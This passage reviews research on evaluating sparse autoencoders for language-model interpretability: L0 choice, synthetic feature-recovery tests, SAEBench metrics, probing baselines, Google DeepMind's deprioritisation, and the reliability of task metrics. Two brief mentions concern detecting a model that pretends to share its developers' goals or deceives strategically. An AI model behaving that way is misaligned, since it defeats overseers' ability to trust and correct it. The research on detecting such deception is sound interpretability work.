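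To test the measure on real models, they trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b at many L0 values. They compared $c_{\text{dec}}$ with performance on over 100 sparse probing tasks, in which a classifier detects a labelled concept from only a few latents. On both models, probing performance was best near an L0 of 200, just above the point where $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply. Most of the open-source SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100. If they are right, most published comparisons cover the part of the curve where a lower error is the least reliable evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

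The case for 200 is indirect, though, because good probing performance doesn't establish that the latents match the model's own features. Chanin and colleagues had earlier found the cleanest first-letter latents in Gemma-2-2B at much lower L0s, near 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second. They used different SAEs and a single narrow task, and they warned against inferring an optimal L0 from it. Still, the best value may well depend on the concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that at an L0 of 750, some latents are active too often and others not often enough.

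They acknowledge other limits. On layer 5 of Gemma, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was nearly flat over a wide range, so it is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at identifying the best one. It also tracked probing performance less closely at high L0. They tested only a few layers, did not test TopK SAEs separately, and assumed that features correspond to linear directions, which may not hold for every feature. The right L0 also depends on the SAE's width. In the toy model, the best L0 for an SAE with only 25 latents was about 7.6 instead of 11, and some mixing of features remained even at that L0.

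### Equal scores, different features

Setting L0 correctly does not guarantee that an SAE will find the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, of which 20 were active on average. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both width and L0 were right. (A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries together, so that its first latents have to reconstruct activations without help from the rest.) When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and only 3 of the 3,200 had a close match in the BatchTopK SAE.

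They then made some features much more common than others, as seems to be the case in language models. At the same width and L0, all four SAEs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common, since a rare feature contributes little to the average error.

On Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs while keeping each latent's direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. These SAEs explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for normally trained ones, and scored 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability. This is weaker evidence against SAEs than it seems, because the constraint leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction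 at right angles to that starting point, far more than two random directions would have in 2,304 dimensions. But the result does suggest that a difference of a few points in variance explained is a poor measure of how well an SAE has learned its directions.

The curve can also rank methods in the wrong order. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a larger synthetic test with 16,384 features, including correlated features and hierarchies like that of pigs and mammals. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best even though they explained relatively little variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time to fit whatever the previous ones left unexplained. They reconstructed activations better by exploiting small overlaps between feature directions, without learning the true features. This suggests that a more flexible encoder can improve the curve through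 a kind of overfitting.

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (July 2026) uses two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), to prove that SAEs with equal scores can lose different information. One SAE reconstructs them as (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), the other as (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Both have a total squared error of 0.25 and use one latent per activation. With the regularisation used in the paper's example, a linear probe trained to detect the first activation outputs 0.50 on it when fitted to the originals, 0.69 when fitted to the first SAE's reconstructions and 0.50 when fitted to the second's. For a probe that detects the second activation, the results for the two SAEs are reversed.

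The same paper tested the idea on GPT-2 small by adding a term to the training loss that penalises changes in such probes' predictions. This reduced the distortion of the predictions by about 11% at nearly the same reconstruction error and L0. However, the proposition is about the information in the reconstruction, not whether individual latents match features. On Pythia-160M, probes restricted to five latents did slightly worse with the new loss.

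### Giving up some fidelity on purpose

If small gains on the curve can come from bad latents, it may be worth accepting a slightly worse curve to get rid of them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in March 2025, in the post announcing that they were giving SAE research a lower priority. They targeted latents that are active on more than about 10% of tokens. Many of these latents seem uninterpretable.

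An L0 penalty does nothing specific to prevent such latents, because it depends only on the total of all the latents' frequencies. Two latents that are each active on 10% of tokens cost the same as one active on 19% and another on 1%. Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency $p_i$, which gives a penalty of the form

$$\lambda \sum_i \left(p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0}\right)$$

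where $p_0$ sets the frequency at which the extra term becomes important. With $p_0$ at 10%, a latent active on half of all tokens costs six times as much as before, while one active on 0.1% of tokens costs only 1% more.

They trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty removed most of the very frequent latents and barely changed the frequencies of the others. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than with standard JumpReLU training, though it compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs. An unweighted average of interpretability scores over latents showed no clear pattern. When they weighted each latent by how often it was active, the new SAEs tended to score better than standard JumpReLU ones. The weighting seems sensible, because without it an SAE could score well with many simple latents for particular word pairs, even if a few incomprehensible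 latents did most of the reconstruction.

The experiment shows that an SAE with a somewhat worse curve can have latents that are easier to interpret, but not that those latents are closer to the model's features. Smith and colleagues say that the frequent latents might represent something real that people have not yet learned to interpret. The penalty might also just split each frequent latent into several less frequent ones that are equally hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues had not tested the new SAEs on practical tasks.

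### When the curve and feature recovery agree

The method with the better curve sometimes finds more of the right features. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a small network to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions. The network represented 22 of them well and dropped the rest. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations, using either an L1 penalty or TopK, and counted a feature as recovered if its absolute cosine similarity to some latent direction was at least 0.90.

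| Method | L0 | Reconstruction loss | Share of the 22 features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 1.00 |
| L1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 0.77 |
| TopK | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 0.53 |
| L1 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 0.27 |
| TopK | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 0.23 |
| L1 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 0.23 |
| TopK | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 0.11 |
| L1 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 0.15 |

Near an L0 of 4, TopK had lower error than L1 and recovered more features. Near 9, its error was still several times lower, but it recovered no more features than L1. As TopK's L0 rose from 4 to 13, its error fell by a factor of about 34, but its recovery fell from all of the features to about a ninth of them. The activations have only eight dimensions, so an SAE with eight or more active latents can reconstruct them well using almost any set of directions.

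Each of the 32 features was present in 5% of inputs, so an input contained 1.6 features on average. Every SAE in the table therefore used more latents than the average number of features present. This may be why Bal's results at an L0 of 4 look so different from those of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who found that the correct dictionary was at a disadvantage when L0 was below the true value.

Even the agreement at 4 is somewhat fragile. Bal kept each SAE's choice of active latents and refitted only their strengths, which reduced the error by 91% for L1 and 65% for TopK. Those reductions, applied to the losses in the table, would give L1 the lower error, although its latents' directions would still be less accurate. A latent that recovers a feature's direction also may not detect that feature. In a later run of the best TopK SAE, two of the 22 matching latents were never active when their feature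 was present alone. Each pointed in almost exactly the opposite direction to its feature and was active for a different one.

In Delisle and Tan's experiments on real models, fidelity improved along with one sign of better latents, their recurrence across training runs. In models where one direction holds most of the variance, each run rebuilt that direction from different latents, and on average 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second run. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 4–39.5%, depending on the model, to 73–99.5%. At the same L0, the new SAEs also damaged the model's predictions up to 44% less. Latents that change with every run are unlikely to be the model's own features, although those that recur could still be wrong in the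 same way each time.

A better curve is most likely to mean better features when L0 is close to the number of features present and well below the number of dimensions, when few features imply one another, and when the methods have similar encoders. Even under these conditions, a better curve doesn't guarantee better features, as the BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs in Korznikov and colleagues' test show. In a real language model, researchers can check the number of dimensions and the encoders, but they don't know how many features are present or how they are related.

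## Does a better curve predict usefulness on practical tasks?

An SAE could be useful without matching the language model's own features. Someone might use its latents to flag harmful requests or remove a piece of knowledge from the model, and researchers can test such uses without knowing the true features. SAEBench collects several such tests. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs for it, covering seven designs, widths from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. They scored the SAEs on eight metrics, only one of which comes from the sparsity–fidelity curve.

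| Metric | What it tests | Did Matryoshka SAEs lead? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the language model predicts text from the reconstruction | No |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can predict from a latent's description which texts activate it | No |
| Sparse probing | Whether a classifier can detect a labelled concept from one latent (or two, or five) | Yes |
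| Absorption | How often the main latents for a first letter miss words that start with it, while other latents fill the gap | Yes |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing some latents removes hazardous biology knowledge and leaves other knowledge intact | No |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change one fact about Paris, such as its country, without changing its language | Yes |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether switching off a few latents stops a classifier for professions from relying on gender | Yes |
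| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether switching off one concept's latents damages the classifier for that concept and spares the others | Yes |

The last column describes SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, at L0 values between 40 and 200.

### A worse curve with better task scores

Training a Matryoshka SAE asks its first few latents to reconstruct the activation alone, then a longer stretch of latents, and so on up to the full width. If $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of lengths, the reconstruction loss is

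$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_{1:m}\|_2^2$$

This works against absorption. In the earlier example, 30% of the tokens about mammals are about pigs. Suppose the shortest stretch holds a single latent. If that latent means "mammal", it leaves only the pig direction unexplained on pig tokens, for an average squared error of 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. If it means "mammal except pig", it is inactive on pig tokens and leaves both directions unexplained, for an average of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly at full width, so their errors differ only on the shorter stretch, where the plain "mammal" latent has the lower error. However, the early latents can no longer specialise in whatever would most reduce the error of the full SAE.

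Below an L0 of 100, Matryoshka SAEs ranked only fifth of the seven designs on the sparsity–fidelity curve, well behind BatchTopK and TopK. Yet they scored best on five of the eight metrics, and Karvonen and colleagues report margins of 30–40% for absorption and SCR. They therefore call the curve "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs.

There was a similar mismatch for SAEs trained with p-annealing, which gradually changes the sparsity penalty during training. They consistently beat Gated SAEs on absorption but had lower loss recovered. Widening an SAE from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability. But absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, and SCR got worse for most of the other designs. However, ReLU SAEs had the worst curve and also the worst results on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. A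 very poor curve may therefore be a useful warning, even if the order among the better designs means little.

These rankings depend on L0. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka SAEs often had no advantage, and ReLU SAEs had the best scores of all for probing with a single latent. Within a design, a higher L0 generally improved fidelity and scores on RAVEL, TPP and absorption, while a lower L0 often made the latents easier for people to interpret. Scores on sparse probing and SCR sometimes peaked in between. No single L0 was best for every task, but Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50–150 as a compromise. The rankings also depend on the language model. The Matryoshka advantage on SCR did not appear on the much smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think small models may represent concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work.

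### Probing against strong baselines

SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with one another. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods beat SAEs on several of its tasks, so the SAE that scores best on a metric may still do worse than another method. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this for probing in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets for tasks such as recognising front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences and AI-written text. Most of their experiments used Gemma-2-9B and the Gemma Scope SAEs.

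To build an SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, then trained a logistic regression on those latents. The baselines applied logistic regression (with and without first reducing the number of dimensions), nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network to the original activations. They compared the methods by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

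Kantamneni and colleagues asked what a practitioner would gain by adding SAE probes to the other five methods. For each dataset, they chose a method by its score on validation data and only then measured it on the test data, because trying many SAE probes and reporting the best test result would favour SAEs by luck. With plenty of balanced training data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly.

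The researchers had expected SAEs to help most when data was poor, because a few meaningful latents should be harder to overfit than thousands of raw numbers. They varied the training set from 2 to 1,024 examples and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, but SAEs brought no meaningful improvement at any setting. Validation scores are a poor guide when data is mislabelled or shifted, so for those cases they compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression, and logistic regression did better on average. One latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after translation into French, because it was not active on the French phrase.

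Stronger baselines also removed most of an apparent gain for SAE probes. Researchers at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but that share fell to 8.7% once the baselines included a probe that learns which tokens to attend to.

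They then asked whether newer SAE designs made better probes. They used SAEs with 16,000 latents from SAEBench, covering eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, with the best L0 for each design. Average probing performance rose slightly with publication date, but the rise was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the spread of the data. Most of these designs had become known for improving the curve, so those gains do not seem to have carried over to probing. However, the test is a little indirect because publication date is an imperfect stand-in for fidelity, since the newest design was the Matryoshka SAE. Eight designs are also too few to rule out a modest benefit.

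*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* provides a more direct but small example. In three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small, those trained with the paper's extra loss term had slightly lower L0 and up to 0.3% lower reconstruction error than the standard ones. They also disturbed the model's predictions on ordinary web text 1–3% less, so by the usual criteria they were a Pareto improvement. But when the model had to complete sentences with the correct one of two names, it was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate with the new SAEs. Gains this small on the curve evidently do not guarantee better performance on a particular task.

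### Google DeepMind's argument

Smith and colleagues explained their change of priorities in the same March 2025 post that introduced the frequency penalty. Their team had also introduced Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, both largely on the strength of their curves. The argument for doing less SAE research runs roughly as follows:

1. Without a list of a model's true features, researchers cannot check directly how well SAEs work. Current SAEs are far from finding such a set of features, if one exists.
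2. An imperfect tool could still be valuable, for instance in checking whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' goals.
3. If SAEs will eventually help with problems that hard, they should already make something new possible. At the least, they should come close to simple methods on a task that people care about for other reasons.
4. SAEs failed to do this on a task chosen to suit them, and other groups found similar failures in probing, unlearning and steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations).
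5. If SAEs were a big step forward, clear successes would not be so hard to find.

Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs are unlikely to transform interpretability soon and that the field had probably invested too much in them. The third premise is the easiest to dispute, because a technique can be useless until its quality crosses some threshold. They partly accept this objection, writing that it is very hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones.

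The task in the fourth premise was to detect whether a user's request to Gemma 2 9B had harmful intent. The researchers trained probes on about 4,000 examples, then tested them on similar requests and on 3,850 requests from other sources, which used kinds of disguise absent from the training data. They hoped that a probe built from a few meaningful latents would not rely on accidental patterns in that data and would therefore do better on the unfamiliar requests.

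The SAE probes generalized worse than an ordinary linear probe on the model's activations, which had an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. A probe on a single latent could not fit the training data well. Probes on about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but distinctly worse on unfamiliar data. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions to measure how much of the loss comes from information missing from the reconstructions. Compared with a probe on the original activations, the AUROC was lower by 0.0018 on familiar data and by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. With the chat-trained SAEs, the drop on unfamiliar data was still 0.039. The information the SAEs discarded therefore mattered mainly on unfamiliar data.

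This last result complicates the case against the curve, because if discarded information causes part of the failure, an SAE with higher fidelity might do better. But the usual fidelity measures average over ordinary text, so an SAE could improve on them without recovering the small part of the activation that matters for detecting harm. The experiment could not show whether a better curve helps, because it compared SAEs with linear probes rather than comparing SAEs whose curves differed in quality.

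Smith and colleagues advise researchers to do much less "hill-climbing on sparsity reconstruction trade-offs". They would rather researchers pick a known flaw, work out its cause and check that a change fixes it. They cite Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example. They still expect SAEs to help with exploring puzzling model behaviour and finding problems in datasets. In their own data, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless examples turned out to contain questions. They corrected this before the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in their datasets without SAEs, although SAEs made the search easier.

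They call the probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own", and say that one failure might only mean that the task is a poor fit for SAEs. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do poorly with a few latents. The right latents may also be missing or badly learned, which better training could fix. Or the SAE may represent accidental patterns as clearly as the real signal, so restricting a probe to a few latents would not favor the signal. A linear probe also scored 0.999, so the task could show that SAEs were worse but left almost no room for them to do better.

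In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post, Neel Nanda's team describes its earlier practice of judging progress by sparsity–fidelity frontiers as a tactical error that slowed the work. Perfect reconstruction would be excellent but looks unrealistic, and nobody knows what a lower but still substantial error implies about what an SAE can do. The post recommends "proxy tasks", objective tests on current models that track a longer-term goal. Success on a good proxy task should make the researchers believe they are closer to that goal.

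In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) reported that in his team's work on practical tasks, SAEs did well when researchers did not know what was happening in a model and needed hypotheses. When they already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, linear probes and steering vectors did better. Nanda also warned that people can optimise a proxy task too hard. For example, a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could get an excellent score and still miss strategic deception.

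### How reliable are the task metrics?

Task metrics can replace the curve only if they can distinguish better SAEs from worse ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) tested this for five of the SAEBench metrics and for a newer version of sparse probing that uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets instead of the original five. It left out the absorption metric, which diagnoses one specific fault, and the unlearning metric, which needs a chat model.

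Chanin first measured the random noise in each metric by scoring one Gemma Scope SAE five times, changing only the random seed. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. With only five runs to estimate $s$, a difference must reach about $2.78 \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$ to be reliable at the 95% level.

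| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, overall disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents switched off | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents switched off | 0.094 | 0.083 |

At this setting, one SAE would have to score nearly twice as high as another on TPP for a single run of each to distinguish them.

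Chanin then scored two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs at 28 points during training on 1.5 billion tokens. With 500 latents switched off, SCR and TPP both fell as training went on, as if the SAEs were getting worse. SCR also fell for both BatchTopK SAEs at its standard setting of 10 latents. Probing on 113 datasets separated the four SAEs well, but no task metric did so as clearly and steadily as mean squared error.

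A harder test used four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, with three training runs of each. Only 7 of 34 metrics showed differences between the variants that could be confidently distinguished from the noise between runs and checkpoints. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, two came from the 113-dataset probing suite and one was RAVEL's disentanglement score. On several others, including SCR at its standard setting, a different variant scored best in each of the three runs. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and only 0.08 for the similar ones, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

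A metric can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations with known features to test whether SAEs whose latents pointed closer to the true directions scored higher. On sparse probing they generally did, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks involving features common enough for the SAEs to learn. For TPP, the correlation was −0.03 at the standard setting. For SCR, it was 0.65 with 10 latents switched off, but −0.31 with 50 and −0.64 with 500. Even with 10 switched off, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

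Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. The better reason for this is that a perfect SAE scores lower than imperfect ones in the synthetic results. Scores that fall during training are weaker evidence, because the fall could be correct. Training lowers the error partly by absorbing and mixing features, so an SAE might really become worse at isolating concepts, but this cannot explain the low score of a perfect SAE. Sparse probing is limited too, because with 16 latents its accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every synthetic SAE, even though some matched the true directions much better than others.

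### What is left of SAEBench's case

Matryoshka SAEs led on five metrics, including SCR and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues based their main results on switching off 20 latents. SCR tracked the true features fairly well with 10 latents switched off but ranked SAEs partly in reverse with 50, so the large Matryoshka lead on SCR is weak evidence.

Of the other three metrics, sparse probing is sound in principle, but SAEBench originally used the noisier five-dataset version, and its scores fell in a narrow range. On 113 datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues found no significant trend of newer designs, including Matryoshka, scoring better. RAVEL's disentanglement score was steady and could distinguish similar SAEs, but it needs a real language model, so nobody has checked it against known features. The absorption metric has had no comparable audit, but it measures a well-understood fault that the Matryoshka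 loss directly discourages, and Matryoshka SAEs had a large lead on it.

That is enough to show that the SAE with the better curve is not always the better SAE. The results for Matryoshka SAEs in SynthSAEBench also support this conclusion. There is much less evidence that Matryoshka SAEs are more useful in practice, because Karvonen and colleagues class sparse probing and absorption as diagnostic tests, which leaves RAVEL as the only practical task among the three.
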